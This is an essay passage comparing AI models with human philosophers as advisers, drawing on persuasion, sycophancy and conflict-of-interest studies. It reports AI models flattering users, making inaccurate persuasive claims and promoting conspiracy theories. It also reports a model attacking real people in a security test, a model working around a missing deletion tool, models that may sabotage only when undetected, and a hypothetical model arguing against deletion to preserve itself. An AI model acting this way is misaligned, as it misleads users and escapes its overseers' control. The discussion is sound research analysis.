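
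The shared pattern supports the idea of a common human starting point, but the variation suggests that people might disagree even after long reflection, as Carlsmith accepts. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the familiar question of whose wishes it should follow, and he takes no stand on either. Laypeople face the same difficulty with human advisers, because a philosopher who reflects as they would might have to share their culture, or even their politics.

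Training models on everyone's writing doesn't solve this problem, because some people have written far more than others. Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers to psychological tests were most like those of Americans and people from similar countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers tended to resemble ChatGPT's (r = −0.70). A user in Ethiopia may therefore have less in common with a model than a user in Ohio does, though she might also have little in common with an American philosopher.

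The argument from values also applies to only some uncheckable questions. As Adelstein observed, human attitudes don't settle whether God exists or which theory of time is true, so a human starting point gives no special reason to expect right answers about them. The same seems true of whether a program is conscious, although a human philosopher can reason from one certain example of consciousness, her own. Carlsmith thinks human attitudes may help settle some questions outside ethics. He suspects that when science overturns our picture of the world, it is partly up to us whether to keep an old concept or drop it. For example, physicists have found no single "now" that holds across the universe, and we may partly choose whether to conclude that there is no present or that the word meant something more local.

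If ethics does depend on what humans would conclude after reflection, researchers could check some answers by giving people the relevant facts and several months to think, then asking what they think. An AI could build a track record by predicting the results. But nobody can give people unlimited time and perfect information, and if people would disagree however long they reflected, there would be no single answer to predict.

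People who share a nature also share its weaknesses. Philosophers are about as vulnerable as everyone else to the order in which they read moral cases, and a layperson who trusts them because their minds are like his own will share many of their mistakes. No human can picture ten billion people, so everyone who thinks about a population that large may underrate it in the same way. Adelstein hopes that superintelligent AIs would be free of such errors. But the models that Cheung and her colleagues tested were more biased towards doing nothing than humans are, so an AI isn't guaranteed to be free of human errors just because it isn't human.

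Humans also have a stake in questions about digital minds. If deleting such a program is wrong, companies will lose money and their customers may lose a useful service. Slaveholders had a similar stake in Aristotle's conclusion about slavery, and how much they had in common with him would have been a poor reason to trust it.

Being human still seems a real advantage on questions about how humans want to live. A philosopher who has been bereaved knows something about grief that may help her judge whether it is wrong to simulate a dead parent. But other bereaved people have this advantage too, and a layperson may have more of it than the philosopher does.

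### Is a human author a sign of quality?

In July 2026 Schwitzgebel offered a more practical reason to prefer human philosophers. Daily Nous, a news site for the profession, published long extracts in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often can't follow the details outside their own specialities, so they need what he calls evidence about evidence. Expert authorship is a sign that a text is worth reading, and he thinks this would hold even if a language model had produced exactly the same words.

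His main reason is that human experts currently "think differently and better" than language models. An expert's choice of words reflects distinctions that she may not be aware of making. He doesn't think she would be as sensitive to those distinctions when approving a model's draft, because it is easy to accept a word that is only roughly right.

One commenter at Daily Nous wrote that when he found a passage by a human philosopher hard to follow, he used to assume that it made sense and would be worth the effort. He did not have that confidence in a difficult passage from Claude, Anthropic's model.

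The sign is useful only if readers know whether the author is human, and they may not be able to tell from the text alone. Schwitzgebel (2023) and two colleagues trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett. For each question, experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer out of five, four of which were the model's. They were right about 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Recent models write much better than GPT-3. Another commenter, Eli Alshanetsky, warned that a journal with a humans-only rule would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches.

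The philosopher Dale E. Miller objected that publication can replace the evidence that authorship provides. He thinks publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such a strong sign of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that published papers vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the topic much longer than the referees.

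Which of them is right depends on how many bad papers the referees let through. Suppose that 20% of the papers humans submit are good, that only 5% of the papers AIs submit are, and that referees accept half of the good papers and 2% of the bad ones. Then 86% of the published human papers will be good, but only 57% of the AI papers, so it still helps to know who wrote them. If the referees accept only one bad paper in a thousand, the figures rise to 99% and 96%, and knowing the author hardly helps. This assumes that referees are equally good at spotting mistakes by AIs and by humans.

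Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on how good the models are. If AIs wrote better philosophy than human experts, the same reasoning would favour reading the AI's paper first.

He is talking about which texts deserve attention, not which are right. A good journal may publish both a defence of the total view in population ethics and an attack on it.

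## Does the limited persuasiveness of human experts protect us?

A reader who finds a defence of the total view and an attack on it in the same journal can judge the arguments without considering who wrote them. She is still assuming that a false view would have been harder to make convincing, even though she is taking advice rather than deferring and so doesn't seem to need evidence that either author is reliable.

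It seems fairly safe to assume that a human philosopher who changes a sceptic's mind had a good case, because most philosophers are not very persuasive. That assumption would not be safe for an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If human experts and AI do differ in this way, that matters even to people who judge arguments for themselves instead of taking anyone's word.

### What does it show if someone convinces you?

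Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that deleting the pleading program is wrong, and an advocate tries to persuade her that it is. If he is right, there is a 60% chance that she will find his case compelling. If he is wrong, the chance is only 20%, because he has worse arguments. If she does find his case compelling, her probability that deleting the program is wrong should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

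Now suppose that a much more persuasive advocate convinces her 95% of the time when he is right and 90% of the time when he is wrong. She may feel just as sure after hearing him, but her probability that he is right should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If either advocate fails to convince her, her probability that he is right should drop to about 33%. But the first advocate fails 60% of the time and the second only 7.5% of the time, so she will rarely learn much from the second.

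How much she can learn from being convinced depends on the gap between an advocate's success rates when he is right and when he is wrong. An advocate who convinced her 95% of the time when right and 10% when wrong would be a better guide than the first man, and also more persuasive, at least about true claims. If another convinced her 5% of the time whether he was right or wrong, he would be mostly harmless, but she would learn nothing from his successes. Limited persuasiveness therefore makes a human expert's successes informative only if the expert does noticeably better when right. Great persuasive skill does limit how informative success can be, though. If an advocate succeeds with 90% of false claims, his success can never justify raising a probability from 50% to more than about 53%, however well he does with true ones.

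Arguments can also be evidence for a listener who can't follow them. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert has a rebuttal to everything her rival offers, while the rival never answers her. He thinks that even a layperson who can't tell whether the rebuttals are good can reasonably infer that the first expert knows more, because that would best explain her performance. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies. They may be a sign that an expert has already thought about the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

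Scott Brewer, a legal scholar whom Goldman cites, warned in 1998 that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide when people will pay a lot for a convincing one. That market flourished in the time of the sophists, the paid teachers of ancient Greece, and does again in courts where each side hires its own witnesses. In the example above, spending money on a more convincing manner would raise the advocate's success rate with false claims as well as true ones.

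A chatbot has this polish on every subject. It also weakens the sign Goldman trusts more, the ability to answer objections. A human who can answer every objection has usually spent years on the subject, but a chatbot will normally produce some answer to every objection, and a layperson may not be able to tell when the answer is bad.

### How far do philosophers move people?

The philosophers Schwitzgebel, Chris McVey and Josh May tried to write arguments that would make people give to charity. Their *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022) reports four experiments comparing philosophical arguments with a story about a child whose life donations had improved. In their early efforts, which Schwitzgebel described in *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020), moving stories about rescued children raised donations, but the arguments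 repeatedly failed to.

He and Cushman therefore offered a prize of $500, plus $500 for a charity of the winner's choice, for an argument that worked. Entrants could not tell stories, describe anything vividly or mention real people. They sent in 90 arguments, and most of the entrants were professional philosophers, psychologists or behavioural economists. Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer won. They wrote that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma, an eye disease, and asked readers what they would give to save their own child's sight.

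Schwitzgebel and his colleagues later tested all 90 entries on about 9,000 people (Schwitzgebel 2024, *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?*). Each participant had a 10% chance of winning $10 and decided beforehand how much of it to give away. People who read the most successful argument pledged an average of $4.88, compared with $3.40 for the rest. Only about 100 people read each argument, so the $4.88 could be off by 50 cents either way. It is also the highest of 90 averages, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

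Arguments that cited experts, such as philosophers, did about as well as those that didn't ($3.47 against $3.39). Arguments that answered specific objections did slightly worse than those that didn't ($3.29 against $3.45), although Goldman would count answering objections as a sign of expertise. Schwitzgebel calls these results tentative, partly because arguments with one such feature often had others too.

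The most successful argument ends with the claim that a $5 mosquito net can save a child's life. Some nets do, but most protect children who would have survived anyway, so saving a life this way costs thousands of dollars on average. A philosopher who explained this might well have raised less money.

Philosophers seem to be more persuasive when they have an hour of someone's time. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch an optional video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the other group. Campus dining-card records for 476 of the students showed that the share of purchases that included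 meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other.

That is a real effect on behaviour, larger than many philosophers would have guessed. But Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the researchers chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are unstable, so the same class might have changed a firmer opinion less. The video may also have contributed as much as the arguments did.

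### How far do AI models move people?

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models, usually for several minutes, about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

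The researchers tried eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's own moral values. The most effective strategy, packing the conversation with facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

But the facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every feature that increased persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average model they tested.

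A year later, some of the same researchers compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved strangers' opinions by 8.3 points in typed conversations, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more.

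The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by only about one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally replied at once with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Typing speed therefore accounts for much of what limits a human expert in these conversations, and typing slowly doesn't stop her from arguing for something false.

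The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues hired the canvassers from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This is reassuring about opinions, but less so about decisions that people make straight away. If a company deletes a million programs without a backup the day after a persuasive conversation, it can't restore them when the effect wears off.

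Conversations that people know are about politics may also be a poor guide to everyday chatbot use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

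In a vote on the question, the eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and the mentions that did appear were brief. People in this group also noticed something, since they were slightly more likely than others to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

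This is reassuring about the risk that a company could secretly steer its customers' politics. It is much less reassuring about philosophical advice, because someone who asks an AI whether digital minds matter has started the open conversation herself. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them also doesn't seem to be enough to protect people, since those in the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them, and it still shifted their views.

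### Are false claims harder to argue for?

An experiment on political opinions can measure how often advocates persuade people, but not how often they do so when they are wrong, because people disagree about which side is wrong. The second measurement requires questions with known answers.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Each quiz taker chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

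Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. By the same calculation as before, if we know only that a quiz taker ended up agreeing with the persuader, the chance that they were both right is 71% for a human persuader and 66% for Claude.

Even these figures make the persuaders look better than they were. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, so a persuader who wrote nothing would have scored 70% on the same measure. The humans' arguments added almost nothing to this, and Claude's lowered it slightly. Compared with people working alone, human persuaders raised accuracy by about 8 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by about 8 when they argued for a wrong one. Claude raised it by 12 and lowered it by 15.

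This is partly because people who start at 70% have further to fall than to rise. Still, the humans were less persuasive than Claude, and when they did persuade people, that was hardly evidence that they were right either. The quiz persuaders also had to argue for whichever side they were assigned, whereas most philosophers believe what they write. So philosophers are less likely to mislead people on purpose, but their sincerity doesn't make their mistakes less convincing.

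In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of these theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

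The model did have one advantage when it argued for the truth, if we treat the sceptical side as the true one. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. On that assumption, someone who began at even odds and found that a model had moved her at least 40 points should be about 70% confident in the side it argued for. That is close to the figure for the first advocate in the invented example, but it applies only to unusually large changes of mind.

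A defender of AI advice could reply that the models persuade people mostly by informing them. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, and telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. If people change their minds because they learn true things, a more persuasive adviser may just be better informed, and its persuasiveness would be no reason for suspicion.

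Later evidence doesn't fit this reply well. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of *accurate* claims. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. People seem to respond to the quantity of apparent evidence, and they can't check it during a conversation.

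Developers can make an AI better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when arguing for them but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to defend a theory, it made no real attempt to do so. GPT-5.2, a later model, mostly argued against the theories when instructed to promote them, while three rival models followed the instruction. So an AI's success at persuading people can be evidence that its claims are true, but only if its developer makes the AI work that way.

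Honesty about individual facts doesn't fully solve the problem. The model that had to be accurate still persuaded some people of false theories, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

### What changes when the question is philosophical?

None of these experiments was about philosophy, where AI's advantage might be smaller. Much of the AI's success came from making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A dispute between the average and total views involves few checkable facts, and a human philosopher can state the main arguments in ten minutes.

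But a philosophical persuader may not need many facts. An AI could turn someone against the average view with the torment case, or against the total view with the ten billion barely happy people. Both examples are fair, and either might convince someone who had heard only that one. Landes and colleagues found that even on everyday dilemmas, people's answers depended partly on which side's argument they had read.

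Mistakes about facts are also easier to correct. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had the model correct its false claims, and belief in the conspiracy theories fell below where it had started. If someone accepts the total view because an AI told her only about the torment case, there is no false claim to correct. She needs to hear about the ten billion people, but she may not know that the AI left anything out.

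Some people have been persuasive enough to do great harm. In 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the American preacher Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana, most of them after he told them to drink poison. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited trained scientists and doctors. Demagogues have won over millions of people. So we can't justify trusting human experts by claiming that no human can make a terrible idea convincing.

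They do suggest that human persuasion takes a lot of work. Jones spent years persuading his followers and moved them to a jungle where they heard few other voices. Even so, most people who heard him preach never joined. A demagogue can reach millions by radio, but he can't answer each listener's doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message it had written. An AI can hold such conversations with a great many people at once.

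Human experts' limits therefore protect us mainly by slowing the spread of their mistakes. This is an advantage over a single AI model that gives the same bad argument to everyone who asks. But it doesn't help a student judge whether an argument that convinced her is good.

She can partly test this herself. If an AI convinces her that the total view is right, she can open a new conversation and ask it to argue for the average view. If she finds that equally compelling, the AI has made a convincing case for at least one false conclusion, since the two views can't both be true. Her conviction is then poor evidence, and she needs some other reason to think the AI is reliable. If only one case convinces her, she has slightly more evidence, but the AI may simply have argued the other side less well.

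## Are human experts' incentives easier to see than an AI's?

A layperson who can't tell whether an argument is good may still be able to find out whether the person making it gains if she believes it. Goldman thinks this is often one of the easier things to learn about an expert. If two experts contradict each other, only one of them has a reason to mislead her, and she has nothing else to go on, she should trust the other. An expert can also be biased without lying, as when a witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly has a financial reason to give strong testimony but may sincerely believe all of it.

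Goldman's example is a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

With a few assumptions, a reader can use these figures to work out how much to discount a company's report. Suppose the nonprofit reports were always right, the companies' drugs were just as good on average, and no good drug got an unfavourable report. Then of every 100 drugs the companies studied, 62 were good and 95 got a favourable or neutral report. A drug with such a report therefore has a 62/95, or 65%, chance of being good, which is hardly better than the 62% the reader would have assumed without any report. An unfavourable report from a company is much more informative, because the company would have preferred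 a favourable one. The companies may have studied more promising drugs, in which case the discount should be smaller.

People could notice the gap between 38% and 5% without knowing which drugs were good, so a similar comparison could work on questions nobody can check. If philosophers paid by AI companies almost always concluded that deleting the pleading program was harmless, while other philosophers often thought it was wrong, a layperson could reasonably discount what the paid philosophers said.

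But this requires some experts who don't share the interest. If drug companies had paid for all the research, only 5% of the reports would have been unfavourable, and readers might have concluded that nearly all new cancer drugs were excellent. Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole discipline matters more than money, partly because outsiders have trouble seeing it. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funding may all get into the habit of overstating their evidence. A field that excludes people with certain viewpoints may overlook evidence those people would have noticed. In both cases, outsiders could mistake the experts' agreement for confirmation.

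### Does it help if experts admit their interests?

Regulators often respond to conflicts of interest by making advisers disclose them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make matters worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students acted as advisers, who examined jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. Others were guessers, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value with the help of an adviser's suggestion. All guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guesser was accurate, but others earned more when the guess was too high.

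The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who wanted accurate guesses suggested an average of $16.48. Those who wanted high guesses suggested $20.16 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 if they did. Guessers who knew about it departed from the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice they received was $4 higher. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for guessers who didn't know about it.

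Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. The coin experiment had a weakness, because people tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. But advisers reacted the same way in a second experiment, where 261 people estimated or gave advice on the prices of local houses. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 when they didn't disclose this and $255,000 when they had to.

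Even people who know that someone is trying to mislead them may not discount what that person says enough. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

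*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker 2020) reviews other experiments in which disclosure worked better. It reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or when the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious who was lying. They expect disclosure to do much less when advisers sincerely believe their biased advice, as most doctors with ties to drug companies probably do. Philosophers usually believe what they write too, and nobody can check their conclusions the way one can check an estimate of the coins in a jar. A reader who learns of a philosopher's conflict of interest knows to discount the philosopher's conclusion, but not by how much.

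### What does a philosopher stand to gain?

Few people would pay a philosopher to prefer the average view in population ethics to the total view. But she may want to look original, get a job, or avoid taking back what she has published.

The wish to publish something new can distort what the public reads even if every philosopher is honest. Suppose twenty philosophers each look for a new argument that programs can suffer, and nineteen decide that theirs don't work. Only the twentieth has a paper to submit. A reader of that paper won't know about the nineteen failures, so she will probably think the case is stronger than she would if she did.

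Prior commitments are the easiest of these pressures for a layperson to see, because a philosopher's books are public. If someone has defended the total view for thirty years, his latest defence of it is weak evidence, and a change of mind would be stronger evidence. Job market pressures are harder to see. A young philosopher may avoid conclusions that would offend potential employers, but outsiders rarely know which conclusions those are. Outsiders also can't see most private interests. For example, many ethicists eat meat and would have to give it up if they concluded that eating it was wrong.

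Money matters more in the debate about digital minds, since some philosophers who write about it work for AI companies. Readers can usually find this out, but they can't tell as easily which conclusion the companies would prefer. In the cancer-drug studies, everyone knew which result the sponsor wanted. In this debate, a company that wants to delete programs freely would prefer the conclusion that programs don't matter, while one that sells artificial companions might profit if customers believed that they do.

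Laypeople can therefore see some of a philosopher's incentives, mainly the financial ones, but they often can't tell which conclusions those incentives favor, and can hardly ever tell how strongly. The expert analogy requires only that an AI's incentives be about as visible as a philosopher's.

### What does training reward?

An AI has no salary or career, so its "incentives" must include anything that pushes its answers away from what the evidence supports. Its training may have rewarded the wrong answers, its developer may have commercial or political reasons to prefer some answers, and the model may have acquired aims that nobody intended.

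One effect of training that researchers have measured especially often is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side in 42% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

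The forum's users could be mistaken, but a newer test depends less on their judgment. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 conflicts to four chatbots twice, once from each person's side. In one, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. A sycophantic chatbot tells whichever of them is asking that they did nothing wrong. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, cleared both people in 82.3% of conflicts when the researchers used the version for software developers, and in 43% when they used the public website. Clearing both would be consistent if neither had done anything wrong, but the forum's users had blamed one person in each pair.

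In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much of it to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

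This bias probably comes in part from the way developers turn language models into chatbots. They show people two answers to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second program to predict these choices and score possible answers, then train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers will get higher scores.

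Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name of the method.) In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects her. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

*e*^(*βd*),

where *β* is a measure of how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If corrections score higher, *d* is negative and the same training makes sycophancy rarer.

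Suppose the multiplier is 4. A model that would have endorsed a user's mistake 1% of the time will now do so about 4% of the time, but one that would have endorsed it half the time will now do so 80% of the time. So the method does the most damage where the model's answers were already mixed. A model that has learned from both sides of the debate about average and total well-being could easily give mixed answers in that debate.

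Shapira and colleagues also tested real scoring programs on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. As the researchers generated more answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on these questions and decreased on the rest.

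A careful rater can look up a fact and reward a model for correcting a mistake, but when nobody can check the answer, she may prefer the one that matches her own opinion. Training could then produce a model that never flatters its users but repeats the moral views of the people who rated it, and users would have no easy way to notice.

Sycophancy is also harder to reduce on questions nobody can check. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a user who is wrong. This requires developers to know when the user is wrong, which they don't in population ethics. Developers could still reward a model for giving the same verdict whichever side the user takes, since they can check that without knowing the right answer.

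### Can users allow for flattery?

People who know that an AI tends to agree with them can discount its agreement, as a reader should discount a drug company's praise of its own drug. Suppose an AI agrees with a woman 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is right. Its agreement should raise her confidence to only 60%, while its disagreement should lower it to 20%. She also knows that the AI is biased towards whatever she told it she believed, whereas she often wouldn't know which view a philosopher is biased towards.

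Users may already make some allowance for a chatbot's flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expected some flattery and, on average, adjusted for it. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, it brought people together less but still didn't drive them apart.

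The effect was about as large for moral decisions as for others, which is encouraging. But people converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts, and population ethics has few of those.

Users can also give a model less to agree with by asking for its opinion before revealing their own. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. The paper's title, *Ask Don't Tell*, is sensible advice for anyone who wants a model's opinion on digital minds.

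### What do developers want, and what did nobody intend?

A developer wants customers to come back, which could give it a reason to flatter them, but this incentive seems to have limits. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

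Customers are less likely to complain about a slant they can't see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the hidden instructions Grok receives with each message. People noticed because the replies were strange. If someone had instructed a chatbot to be slightly more doubtful about the moral status of programs, probably nobody outside the company would have known.

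A company could also pay a philosopher to express such doubts. But it would have to persuade her to take the money, and readers could compare her new papers with her old ones. A developer can change what a model says to all its users in a single update.

Even a developer with good intentions may not get the model it wanted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied why one of Anthropic's models had tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulations of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

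The mismatch means that a user can't discover what drives a model by asking for its moral opinions, though, as with ethicists who eat meat, it doesn't show that the stated opinion is wrong. Anthropic found in its own investigation that its models had an unintended tendency to disregard or misread evidence that they were operating on the real internet. If a model had also acquired an aim of avoiding deletion, it would have a reason to argue that deleting programs is wrong, and its arguments might look exactly like those of a model without that aim.

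### Can people inspect an AI more closely than a philosopher?

A defender of AI advice can reply that people can examine an AI, at least in part, in ways they don't examine philosophers. Developers can publish an account of what they rewarded in training, and researchers can give the AI the same test a thousand times and study its internal workings.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains how the company wants the model to behave and why, and that it uses in training. The constitution tells Claude not to flatter people, and generally to put safety, meaning not undermining human oversight of AI, ahead of its other ethical aims if they conflict. It also treats Claude's moral status as an open question. If someone asks Claude about digital minds and it answers that the matter is uncertain, they can see that Anthropic trained it on a document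 that takes this position. They would struggle to learn as much about how a philosopher's supervisors influenced him.

But the constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants, and it doesn't show what the training achieved. Readers can't tell from it whether the people or programs that scored Claude's answers followed it, or whether Anthropic has aims that the document leaves out. It is also a kind of disclosure, and Cain's experiments suggest that readers who know about an influence may not discount enough for it.

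Testing can show more about how a model behaves. A philosopher who heard the teenager's story and then the mother's would recognise the same case, but a chatbot given them in separate conversations would not, unless its developer had given it a memory. Researchers could ask a model thousands of times whether deleting a program is wrong, changing only whether the user owns the program or is fond of it, or whether it belongs to the model's own developer or a rival. They would have found a bias if the verdict changed with these details, but a consistent verdict would not rule out a bias that affects every answer equally.

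Tests also show little about situations unlike those tested. If a model passes 300 tests chosen at random from the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that it will fail in fewer than about 1% of those situations. But nobody can choose tests at random from future conversations, and a capable model may recognise a test. AISI found no sabotage when it tested three of Anthropic's models as research assistants, but warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Results also depend on which version is tested, as DeepSeek's scores of 82.3% and 43% show. Klem and Peters found that the public versions of chatbots were generally more sycophantic than the developer versions, which most researchers test.

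Some researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that tend to accompany a particular concept, then watch when those patterns appear. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model needed to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. As it did so, a pattern that Anthropic's researchers associate with guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The final version seemed to behave better.

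Researchers might use a method like this to catch a model that internally represents an argument as bad while recommending it to a user, which nobody can do with a philosopher. But the pattern's label is the researchers' interpretation, and finding the pattern doesn't show that the model felt guilty or that guilt affected what it did. The method also can't detect a bias that the model doesn't represent as one, just as a lie detector could miss the bias of a sincere expert witness. And a layperson can't read these patterns herself, so she has to take the word of specialists, many of whom work for the company that sells the model.

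## Can many AIs replace many independent human experts?

A layperson who can't assess an adviser can at least consult another. Patients get second opinions before surgery, and someone wondering whether it would be wrong to delete the pleading program can read several philosophers on digital minds. She could also ask four chatbots from four companies in a few minutes.

Experts who disagree in public help her even if she can't follow everything they say. Rivals look for each other's mistakes, so a philosopher who defends the average view in population ethics can expect someone to raise the torment case, which a lay reader might never have thought of. When experts are split, she can also see that she shouldn't rely on just one of them. The philosophers in the PhilPapers survey were split over whether any future AI system would be conscious, so she shouldn't treat one philosopher's confident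 answer as settling the question.

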